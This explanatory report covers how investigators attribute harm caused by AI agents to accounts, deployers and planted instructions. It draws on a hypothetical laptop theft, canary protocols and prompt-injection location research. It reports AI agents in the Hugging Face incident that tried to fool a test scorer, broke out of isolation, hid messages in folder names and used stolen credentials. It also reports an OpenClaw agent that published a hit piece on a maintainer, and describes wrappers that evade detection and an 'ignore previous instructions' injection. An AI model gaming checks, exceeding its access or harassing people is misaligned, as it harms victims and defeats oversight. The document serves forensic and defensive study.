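Huong had a history of pranks too. Her lawyers showed two videos from 2016, and a YouTube producer said he had paid her about $13 for each. The lawyers also showed footage from Hanoi's airport dated 2 February 2017, in which she apparently touched a man's face from behind, according to Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*.

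The physical evidence against Huong was stronger than that against Siti Aisyah. Footage showed Huong clasping her hands over Kim's face. The investigator conceded that no clear footage showed Siti Aisyah touching him and that her DNA was not on his body or clothes. Siti Aisyah told the South China Morning Post that Huong had reached Kim first and that she herself had run away.

In August 2018, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that both women had a case to answer. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that he rejected the prank explanation and inferred an intention to kill. His reasons were that the attack targeted Kim's eyes, where the poison would penetrate faster, and that the women then hurried to separate washrooms, looking tense before they washed their hands and relaxed afterwards.

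The washing has an innocent explanation. Gooi told the court that the organisers had asked Siti Aisyah to wash her hands after earlier pranks with baby oil. He later told the South China Morning Post that nobody had told the women to wash, and that they did so only because the liquid was oily. He may have meant only the day of the attack, but an investigator would want to confirm that. He added that nobody had told them to wear gloves, which anyone who knew the liquid was VX would have had a strong reason to want.

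Police also had footage of Huong wiping a stranger's face at the airport two days before the killing, which they described as "practicing", according to The Japan Times (2017). A killer might rehearse like that, but a performer who believed the show was real would do the same. The footage can't show which she was, because the deception gave the women an innocent reason for every visible step. Evidence of what the organisers told them would have been much more informative, but the organisers had left the country.

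No court decided what either woman knew. On 11 March 2019, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason, which was not an acquittal (DW, *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*). Three days earlier, Malaysia's attorney general had agreed in writing to Indonesia's request to drop the charge (Free Malaysia Today, *Siti Aisyah freed on Indonesia’s request, says AG*, 2019). Indonesia's president had also lobbied for this. Malaysia's prime minister said that the withdrawal followed the rule of law and that he knew of no negotiations (The Jakarta Post, *Malaysia PM says release of Siti Aisyah in N Korea case*, 2019).

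Prosecutors at first refused to do the same for Huong, and Vietnam then pressed for her release. On 1 April she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, causing hurt by dangerous weapons, and received a sentence of three years and four months, including time served (DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019)). She left prison in May. Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* concludes that Malaysia put diplomacy first. That is probably right about how the cases ended, though the weaker evidence against Siti Aisyah may also help explain why she went home first.

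Four North Korean suspects had flown out on the morning of the killing. The lead investigator agreed in court that the missing men, including James and Chang, should be on trial. At the end of March 2017, Malaysia also allowed three North Koreans whom police had wanted to question to go home. This was part of a deal that freed nine Malaysians held in Pyongyang, according to Reuters' *North Korean murder suspects go home with victim's body*. Malaysia's police chief said that officers had interviewed and cleared the three before they left, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

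On 22 February 2018, before the trial ended, the US secretary of state determined that North Korea's government had used chemical weapons. The notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by North Korea* (2018), imposed sanctions but did not mention Kim. Pennington (2018), in *State Department determines North Korea used chemical weapons*, reported that the department had given no justification for the finding. On 6 March, a spokeswoman said that North Korea had used VX to assassinate Kim, according to Eurasia Review's *US Sanctions North Korea For Assassination Of Kim Jong Nam*.

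Five months later, Azmi said that he could not rule out a political assassination but had seen no concrete evidence of one. He was judging the evidence before his court, whereas a government that blames another state can rely on intelligence it never publishes. The women could not have supplied the missing evidence. Siti Aisyah could describe two recruiters, their payments and their promises, but she had no way of knowing who had sent them. Tom knows even less, because he has only an account name.

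### Why suspicion settles on the intermediary

People will tend to suspect Tom because he is easy to find and physically moved the laptop. Carro and Lagnado's role-swap experiment gives a reason to resist that tendency. Participants rated the human hacker as more of a cause than the AI that gave the order, even though they gave nearly the same answer for both when asked how likely the loss would have been without each. Being last in the chain does not fully explain this, because they also rated the human as more of a cause when the human gave the order.

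Participants gave a higher score to the human or the AI when only that party had chosen the crime. When an AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack accounts, the human scored 92 and the AI scored below 30. This suggests people might judge Tom more leniently once they accept that he knew nothing. But the participants read exactly what each party had done, whereas an investigator starts with footage of a man and has to work out the rest.

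The way an investigator describes the AI may also affect how responsible the person seems. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's score as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done nothing different. A report on the laptop theft that lists the model, the agent software and the payment tool as separate causes could make Ines look less responsible without adding any facts about her.

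## Tracing the agent to an account

The investigator finds a listing, a poster identifier and some messages on Tom's phone, but not the name of whoever runs the agent. The company that hosts the model probably has that name on a customer account. But the investigator doesn't know which company that is, and nobody there knows that a customer is connected with a missing laptop.

### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

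Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. The marketplace and the repair shop have records of the errand, but not of the model or the account behind it. The provider has the model's text and the customer's account, but doesn't see Tom walk out of the shop with the boxes. Its logs for that hour may cover millions of sessions (single conversations or agent runs), and one that arranges the collection of some laptops looks like ordinary office work.

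The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the victim's evidence and the AI company's evidence can remain unconnected, even when experts hold both. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and the credentials the attacker had accessed. But Hugging Face could not identify the model, or tell whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or run an open one privately. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

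OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know what the agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how its staff found out. On 17 July they asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, since OpenAI was a customer. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own research network led them to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Nothing yet connected that alert to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

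Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

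The two sides connected their inquiries because each happened to hold identifiers that the other recognised. If the agents had emptied the storage account, OpenAI would have had less reason to call.

### Which agents took part

OpenAI was running its own agents, so identifying the company also identified the account. But tens of thousands of agents had run on the same test. The agents had been leaving each other messages as folder names in a shared software store, beginning each message with "zz". METR's investigators searched for the store's name followed by those letters and worked mainly from the 1,196 transcripts they found. To check their coverage, they looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the message traffic.

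Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with some safeguards off. Many had been told to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited, and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, largely to help the others.

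METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to its timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and OpenAI's first statement described the goal in much the same way. METR's version deserves more weight because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their goal from their commands. But METR could not run the research model to test its conclusion because OpenAI had locked it away.

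### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose to create a shared identifier on purpose. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary where the agent will read it and asks providers to look for it. Deployers don't have to register their agents in advance, as they would under the identity schemes that others have proposed. In the laptop case, if the agent still reads the shared mailbox, the protocol would work like this:

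1. Inject. The authority arranges for the repair shop to email the agent about its recent collection, quoting a reference that nobody has used before, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
2. Request. The authority notes when the agent read the email. It sends the reference to each participating provider, with a narrow time window that allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Search. Each provider checks what went into the model in every session active during that window. The search runs inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' text.
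4. Return. The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the authority for investigation or legal process.

Some agents don't accept messages from outside, so the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next company on a list it is working through, and plant the canary there. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

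If the contractor has already switched the agent off, it is too late to plant a canary. But Chocron and colleagues also count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as a canary if it is unique within the window, and Tom may have accidentally supplied one. If he wrote "shop's shut till two, there's a bloke up a ladder outside", the agent probably passed that sentence to the model, and the provider can search for it as long as it keeps the log.

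### Exact strings and recognisable properties

A reference number is a *lexical canary*, a distinctive string that the provider finds by matching the text. Searching for it takes little compute, and a long random one will almost never turn up in somebody else's session. But it disappears if anything rewrites the text before the model reads it. This can happen innocently, for example when a phone agent's speech recognition mishears the number or a browsing agent summarises a page.

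A *semantic canary* is a property of the content, such as its meaning, style or structure. For example, the caller might sound angry, or a web page might have the layout of a library catalogue. The provider detects the canary with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise that property, so it can still be detected if the wording changes.

A single property, such as the caller being angry, is too common to identify a session. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a longer list, keeps the selection secret from the deployer, and plants them all. If it plants *k* properties, the provider reports a match when it finds at least *m* of them in a session. Suppose each property occurs in one ordinary session in ten, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary session contains at least three of a particular five is then about 0.9%, and the chance of at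 least four is about 0.05%. Setting *m* below *k* allows the right session to match even if some properties are lost in transmission. A higher *m* reduces false matches but misses more of the sessions the authority is looking for.

### How well it worked

Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent: one that holds conversations, one that collects web pages, and one that tries to break into practice websites. When nothing altered the input, exact matching recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a practice site's responses. With web pages, the main risk was losing the canary before it reached the model. The paper charts only the top eight of thirty canaries. Of those eight, each one in visible text still got through more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the content first.

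The paper gives results for semantic canaries at a looser and a stricter setting for each kind of agent. Recovery is the share of marked sessions that the provider finds, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions that match.

| Agent | Signals planted (*k*) | Matches needed (*m*) | Recovery | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
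| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web, stricter | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Conversation, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Cyber, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% |

The cyber results are the least reliable because they rest on only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match moves the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The conversation and web tests each used roughly 180,000 to 200,000 unmarked examples, but a language model wrote the conversations. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have inflated recovery by giving the classifier more to find. None of the tests used a real provider's logs, where the mix of customers would be far more varied.

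A deployer who wants to avoid detection can put a wrapper, a layer of software that rewrites incoming text, between the outside world and the model. Exact strings do not reliably survive this rewriting. Semantic canaries usually survived general rephrasing. With five signals planted, recovery fell to 96.2% for web pages, 92.9% for cyber sessions and 83.1% for conversations. A wrapper that had the full list of possible properties and targeted them reduced recovery further, to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for cyber sessions and 19.2% for conversations.

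Chocron and colleagues argue that such evasion is self-defeating, because the wrapper also destroys information the agent needs. In a conversation test with nine signals, targeted rewriting doubled message length and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, yet recovery was still 84.7%. They did not measure the damage at five signals, where the wrapper worked best, so we don't know how much information a deployer would lose by hiding in that case. The contractor in the laptop case has no such wrapper, and a reference number would probably be enough to find him.

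### Why one match is weak evidence

A false-match rate of 0.20% sounds small, but the provider applies it to every session in the window. Suppose that 10,000 sessions were active and one of them belongs to the agent. At the stricter conversation setting, the search has a 79% chance of finding the right session. It also produces about 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 false matches. If the investigator picks one match from the list, the chance that it is the right one is roughly

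0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 20) ≈ 4%.

The investigator can repeat the search with a new random draw of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two results are independent, the expected number of false matches falls to 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.04. The right session matches both times with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%, and a session that matches twice is the right one about 94% of the time.

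| Sessions in window | Draws | Chance of keeping the right session | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 79% | 20 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 62% | 0.04 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 62% | 4 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 49% | 0.008 | 98% |

Each extra draw also raises the chance that the investigator loses the right session, so an empty result after three draws is only weak evidence that the provider doesn't host the agent.

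The assumption of independence is probably too generous. A long, rambling session with many of the listed properties could match by chance on both draws. If one in ten of the 20 false matches matched again, two would remain, and the chance that a double match is right would drop from 94% to about 24%. Chocron and colleagues don't claim independence even for properties within one session, and say that how often properties occur together has to be measured.

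Large customers are also more likely to match by chance if the investigator compares accounts instead of sessions. An account with 500 sessions in the window would produce one false match per search on average, so it could easily turn up twice without any connection to the theft.

For these reasons, a semantic match is best used as a lead. The paper presents it this way, with the provider returning candidates for someone to review. An investigator with 20 candidate accounts can check which of them was generating a job listing at the minute Tom's appeared. That check uses different evidence, so it is less likely than another draw to repeat the same mistake.

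### Watermarks and model fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that a model writes. In the best-known kind, the software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and makes the model more likely to choose green words. Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text written by a person should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is almost six standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence of the watermark. A 30-word job listing with the same proportion has 21 green words instead of the expected 15, which is only about two standard deviations above. Tom's listing may therefore be too short to provide strong evidence. Paraphrasing also weakens the pattern.

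Fingerprinting identifies a model from its behaviour, for instance from its answers to carefully chosen questions or from a signal the developer built into it.

Even a perfect result from either method would identify only the model. Thousands of customers may use that model on the same day, and the text it generates for all of them carries the same watermark. Chocron and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the signal, because watermarks and fingerprints come out of the model, while accounts exist only in the provider's records. To find the account, the authority needs something that went into the session and that the provider can look up.

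Knowing the model would still help an investigator decide whom to ask. Hugging Face spent days without that information. It helps less with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because several companies may host it and a deployer can run it without any of them.

### Getting a provider to search

Investigators have already used known text to find an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what a Forbes reporter called the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared prompts and replies. The warrant quoted two prompts and the distinctive replies to them, and asked for the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI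 supplied a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public, so we don't know how much the search helped identify the suspect.

Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was narrow enough to make a false match highly unlikely, because it concerned one user and long, unusual replies, but worries about later warrants. American police have used "reverse warrants" to ask Google for everyone who searched for a given phrase, which can identify a pizza driver along with an arsonist. A warrant for everyone whose session matched three vague properties out of five would raise the same objection, since the 20 false matches in the example above would be uninvolved customers.

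It is also unclear how far a provider would comply with such a request. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which a canary request can't do. Under the policy, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and replies, while a subpoena may be enough for account details. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) examined a Homeland Security affidavit whose citations suggest that the government regards ChatGPT prompts and replies as communications covered by the Stored Communications Act, the American law on obtaining stored messages.

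OpenAI's policy also says that the company will preserve data for 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if asked, which leaves time to argue about the search. The company tells users about a demand for their data before complying, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the request secret from the deployer, but an investigator may need a court order to secure that secrecy.

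The policy does not cover private litigants, so the clinic could not use it to find out whom to sue. Investigators abroad may have to go through a treaty process between governments, which can take longer than the logs are kept.

### Payments, marketplace accounts and network addresses

In the laptop case, the investigator might not need a canary, because they can trace the card used to pay Tom through its issuer to the contractor, who can say which provider the agent uses. Chocron and colleagues accept that such ordinary methods are sufficient for individual incidents, but they object that each case requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. The canary is therefore most useful when the payment can't be traced, or when there are too many cases to investigate one by one.

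Network data is often less helpful than it looks. Much of the activity against Hugging Face came through a container, a walled-off software environment, that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The agents had broken into it, so anyone who traced the traffic to its apparent source would have reached another victim. But Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the container and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes.

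The agents also worked through other people's accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. OpenAI also reported that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and staging area and another to store data. Like the deployer of a hijacked agent, the owners of those accounts provided access without knowing it. A stolen marketplace account or payment card can mislead an investigator in the same way.

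### When the trail stops short of a person

A deployer who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no provider log to search. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers during its investigation because commercial models had refused to process the attackers' commands, and none of the data left the company. An attacker with the same setup would have the same privacy. Chocron and colleagues exclude such self-hosted agents from their protocol, though they include open models that a hosting company runs for its customers. They expect many malicious deployers to keep using hosted models because that is the easiest way to get the best ones. This may be true for the most demanding attacks, but an agent doesn't need the best model to hire someone to move three boxes.

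If a company buys access to a model and resells it, the provider's log may show only the reseller's account. The investigator then has to make the same request to the reseller, which may have kept poorer records or none.

The protocol also depends on the provider's honesty. A provider that colludes with the deployer or ignores the request can return nothing, and outsiders cannot tell this from a search that found no match. So if no provider finds the agent, it may be running on private hardware, its provider may not have taken part, or the classifier may have missed it.

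Even when the provider cooperates and the agent is matched to the right account, the account may lead to the wrong person. It may be stolen, or it may belong to someone who lent their name to it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a proposed identity system for agents in China, calls someone who lends their name this way a straw principal, meaning a definite legal person who is not the party actually responsible. In the laptop case, the account does belong to the contractor, but that doesn't establish how the clinic's code got into the session.

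## Finding where the harmful instruction came from

The contractor's account paid for the session that sent Tom to the repair shop, so the agent must have picked up the clinic's collection code during that session or brought it in from an earlier one. The investigator searches the transcript for the first mention of the third laptop. If Ines typed the code, she will need to explain why, but if a stranger emailed it, the contractor may be as much a victim as the clinic.

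### What an agent reads before it acts

Before each step, the agent's software combines text from several sources into one long input for the model, and different people can write to each source.

| Layer | In the laptop case | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rules | Trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with theft | The developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions about errands and spending | The contractor |
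| User's request | "Get back the laptops we sent for repair" | Ines, or anyone using her login |
| Memory | Notes the agent saved during earlier jobs | The agent, and indirectly the author of anything it has read |
| Tool results | Emails, web pages, replies from the marketplace | Anyone who can send an email or edit a page |
| Other agents' messages | A quote from a courier firm's agent | Whoever runs that agent, or has misled it |

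*CausalArmor* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, sorts most of the text an agent reads into the user's request, trusted system text and untrusted passages from outside. The agent is supposed to treat untrusted passages as information rather than orders, but nothing in the model enforces that. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that language models have no clear definition of "instruction" or "data", so a model can follow a sentence in an email as if it were an order.

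### Searching for the first appearance

An ordinary log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes, it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The easiest way to narrow this down is to search for an exact value. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, set out a procedure for bank transfers that also suits Tom's errand:

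1. Take a value that the harmful action depended on, here the clinic's collection code.
2. Check whether it occurs in the user's own request.
3. List every outside record containing it that the agent received before the action.
4. If the agent named its sources when it acted, check which of those records it named.

The last step requires a table matching each input number to its source, and this table is easy to lose. Without it, an agent's statement that it relied on "input 3" doesn't show which email it used.

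Yun and colleagues gave two AI readers the records of 64 actions by a simulated banking agent. Without the table, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found every earlier occurrence of the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases that nobody could settle without the table, it made an unsupported claim about which source the agent had cited. Twenty-two of those claims were correct, which is a problem for investigators because checking them against the truth wouldn't reveal that they were guesses. A simple matching program answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in every case, so investigators should use it for exact values.

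A program can't search for a goal in the same way, because a goal like "collect everything that's ready" has no fixed wording. Someone has to read backwards from the listing to find where the idea of a third laptop first appears.

If the code first appears in Ines's request, that is evidence that she wanted the clinic's laptop, although she may have copied the code from someone else's list or another person may have used her login. If she instead asked for "everything that's ready" and the code was in a genuine email to the clinic, the contractor has to explain why the agent could read that mailbox, and the model's failure to check who owned the laptop is part of the cause. If text the agent read told it to add the code, that suggests an outside adversary, unless the user planted the text to hide their own role.

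If the search finds no source for a goal, that is some evidence of overreach, because a model can invent a plan or a threat without anyone suggesting it. A working collection code is much harder to invent, so if the clinic's code appears nowhere before the listing, a missing record is the more likely explanation.

### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, the coder in the case that Krook reports. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun had proposed a small speed improvement, and he closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to the post, as Willison recorded at the time.

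The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work with little supervision. OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session that describes who they are. Rathbun's deployer later published the agent's file, which The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

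The file doesn't fit neatly into one layer of the table. According to The Decoder, OpenClaw's standard template includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," addressed to the agent. Any line in the file may therefore come from the template, the deployer or the agent.

The deployer came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. They said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. But between two denials they wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that they left out a "not", but the sentence as written is a confession, so an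 investigator would have to ask what they meant.

Shambaugh also had the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the posting, because a person would have stopped to sleep. It is much weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the deployer could have sent the agent a message naming the target shortly before it published the attack.

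Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

- **The agent acted without direction: 75%.** It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and they contained obvious factual errors. Their style was typical of AI, whereas the deployer's own post had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling.
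- **The deployer ordered or approved the attack: 20%.** The deployer is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time and may have invented the whole account. They waited six days to come forward.
- **A person wrote it while pretending to be an AI: 5%.** No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and people do pose as agents.

These are the judgements of one person, the victim, but he sets out his evidence in enough detail for readers to disagree with him. He notes that the SOUL.md in the deployer's post matches the copy in a post by the agent, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the deployer could upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies may not be independent evidence.

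The 75% also covers two different scenarios. Either the deployer wrote a combative file and left the agent to run on its own, or the agent made the file more combative by editing it. The deployer said they didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. They also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where it could have picked up other people's text. Shambaugh doesn't separately estimate the odds that an outsider planted an instruction.

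The exact scenario matters for attribution because it determines whether the deployer was malicious or careless. Shambaugh thinks it doesn't matter much, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace, which is fair as a warning to the public. The edit history of SOUL.md and the deployer's messages from the first eight hours might show which scenario is right, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub. The model providers may not individually be able to supply the missing evidence, because the deployer said they had switched between several companies' models so that none could see everything the agent was doing.

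### How planted text makes the deployer an intermediary

If hidden text in an email caused the agent to add the third laptop, the contractor was an unwitting intermediary too. The agent acted on the text using the access the contractor had given it, including access to the mailbox and the payment card. The marketplace's and card issuer's records lead to the contractor, who did nothing that day. The adversary never logged in to anything, so the account's login history looks normal.

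To clear the contractor, the investigator needs to find the planted line and then find out who sent it.

Jia and colleagues built PromptLocate to find such text after an attack. It works in three stages.

1. Split. The program cuts the email into short segments at sentence breaks and wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next.
2. Find the instruction. A detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key doesn't come back, something in the text has probably redirected the model. PromptLocate tests groups of segments, starting from the beginning, because half an instruction may not trigger the detector on its own.
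3. Find the data that goes with it. Planted text often includes material that isn't an instruction, such as a code or an address. For the segments after an instruction, the program measures whether including them makes the rest of the email less likely, according to a small language model. If so, they probably don't belong there.

Suppose the email has eight segments and the instruction is in the sixth. The detector passes segments 1–4, flags 1–6 and passes 1–5, so three tests are enough to locate the instruction. The program removes the sixth segment, checks for planted data and repeats the search until the detector passes all the remaining text.

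In tests on ordinary language tasks, at least 95% of the words that PromptLocate marked were planted, and it found at least 95% of the planted words. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, it found 96% of the planted words in the banking tasks but only 73% in the workplace-chat tasks. Removing what it found in the workplace-chat tasks still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%, so it had probably found the words that mattered most to the attack.

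In another test, Jia and colleagues hid an instruction by splitting it across three product reviews, then mixed these with seven genuine ones. When their detector checked each review separately, it missed 32% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones. Checking the reviews in groups reduced these errors to 2% and 1%. Each review belongs to a user account, so a flagged review identifies someone to investigate. However, the test covered only 30 products, and the same researchers planted the reviews and built the detector.

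PromptLocate can't find a lie that contains no instruction. An adversary could write to Ines's firm, "Your third laptop is ready, code 7731", and the agent would routinely collect it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only of limited use against this kind of misinformation. The investigator would do better to check how many laptops the firm had sent for repair.

### Which text drove the action

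Another approach starts from the action and measures how much each piece of text contributed to it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, show a model the transcript one item at a time and record how likely the model then considers the action that the agent actually took. The score for item *i* is

log P(action | items 1 to *i*) − log P(action | items 1 to *i* − 1).

If reading email 12 raises the probability of posting Tom's listing from 1% to 60%, the email's score is log(0.60 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.1. An email that makes no difference scores zero. The method then scores each sentence of the most influential items, partly by removing it and measuring how far the probability falls.

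In one test case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send private address data to an outsider, and the agent did so. The method identified the email and then that sentence. Across all the test cases, human annotators had also chosen the method's top-ranked sentence 94% of the time. But there were only eight cases, and the annotators were judging what had probably influenced the model, which they couldn't observe either.

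In the laptop case, this score would be high for innocent emails too. The model can't predict a collection code it hasn't read, so the emails containing the firm's own two codes would also make the listing much more likely.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this problem with a related score. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice but leaves it to look up her account number. The number has to influence the payment, even though the user chose whom to pay. They built 24 matched cases that kept the action the same but moved the source of one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool. By this score, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user had not authorised.

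The result weakens the assumption that the user's instruction mainly drives an agent's actions in normal use, while planted text drives them during an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that blocks suspicious actions, relies on this assumption. When Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could have been chance. An influence score can help an investigator decide which email to read first. To determine whether Ines had authorised the agent to collect whatever that email named, the investigator needs to examine her request and the firm's arrangements with the repair shop.

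### Instructions from an earlier session

Sometimes the investigator traces the harmful instruction to the agent's memory. The investigator then has to find out what put it there, perhaps weeks before the errand.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Quivr, an application that answers questions from stored documents. An attacker sent a chat message containing false information, which Quivr saved. When a user later asked about Nvidia's share price, Quivr retrieved the message and repeated the falsehood. An investigator who stopped at the memory database would have found the stored falsehood but not how it got there.

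Their tool, Origin, analyses an application's source code to find the function call that first let the malicious content in. An analyst using it identified the right call in all eight test incidents. That can save hours, since in one application the analyst still had 1,518 candidates after using the logs to rule out others. But Origin is meant for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. It doesn't cover agents like those on OpenClaw, where the model chooses the next step, so it wouldn't have helped Shambaugh and probably wouldn't help with Ines's agent.

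When a session writes a file, *AgentLoupe* (2026) labels the file with that session, then recovers the label when another session opens it. In one test, a session added a line to an instruction file so that ordinary requests would also trigger a harmless dummy command. A later session read the file and ran the command, and the label identified the session that had planted the line. This works only if the deployer installed the system before the attack.

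### When several agents worked on the task

Suppose the contractor had used three agents. The first reads the mailbox and lists the codes, the second checks the list against the firm's inventory, and the third hires Tom. The first lists the clinic's code, and the second fails to notice.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there are several, it chooses the earliest. Correcting either of the first two agents' mistakes would have saved the clinic's laptop, so this rule selects the first agent, which read the mailbox. The rule is sensible for engineers deciding where to start repairs, but it doesn't establish that the first agent was more at fault than the one whose whole job was to check.

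"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" describes a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which three experts labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

Results have since improved, though unevenly. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) reported a method that found the right step in 55.2% of runs, and the right agent in 71.2%, for systems that an algorithm had assembled. For a system that engineers had designed by hand, the method found the right step in only 29.3% of runs, compared with about 9% for the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested on that system.

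A newer test set, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted a known error and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that methods now get nearly all the single-agent runs right, so it tests only on runs with several agents. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one that arose naturally, so methods that score well on this set may do worse on a real incident.

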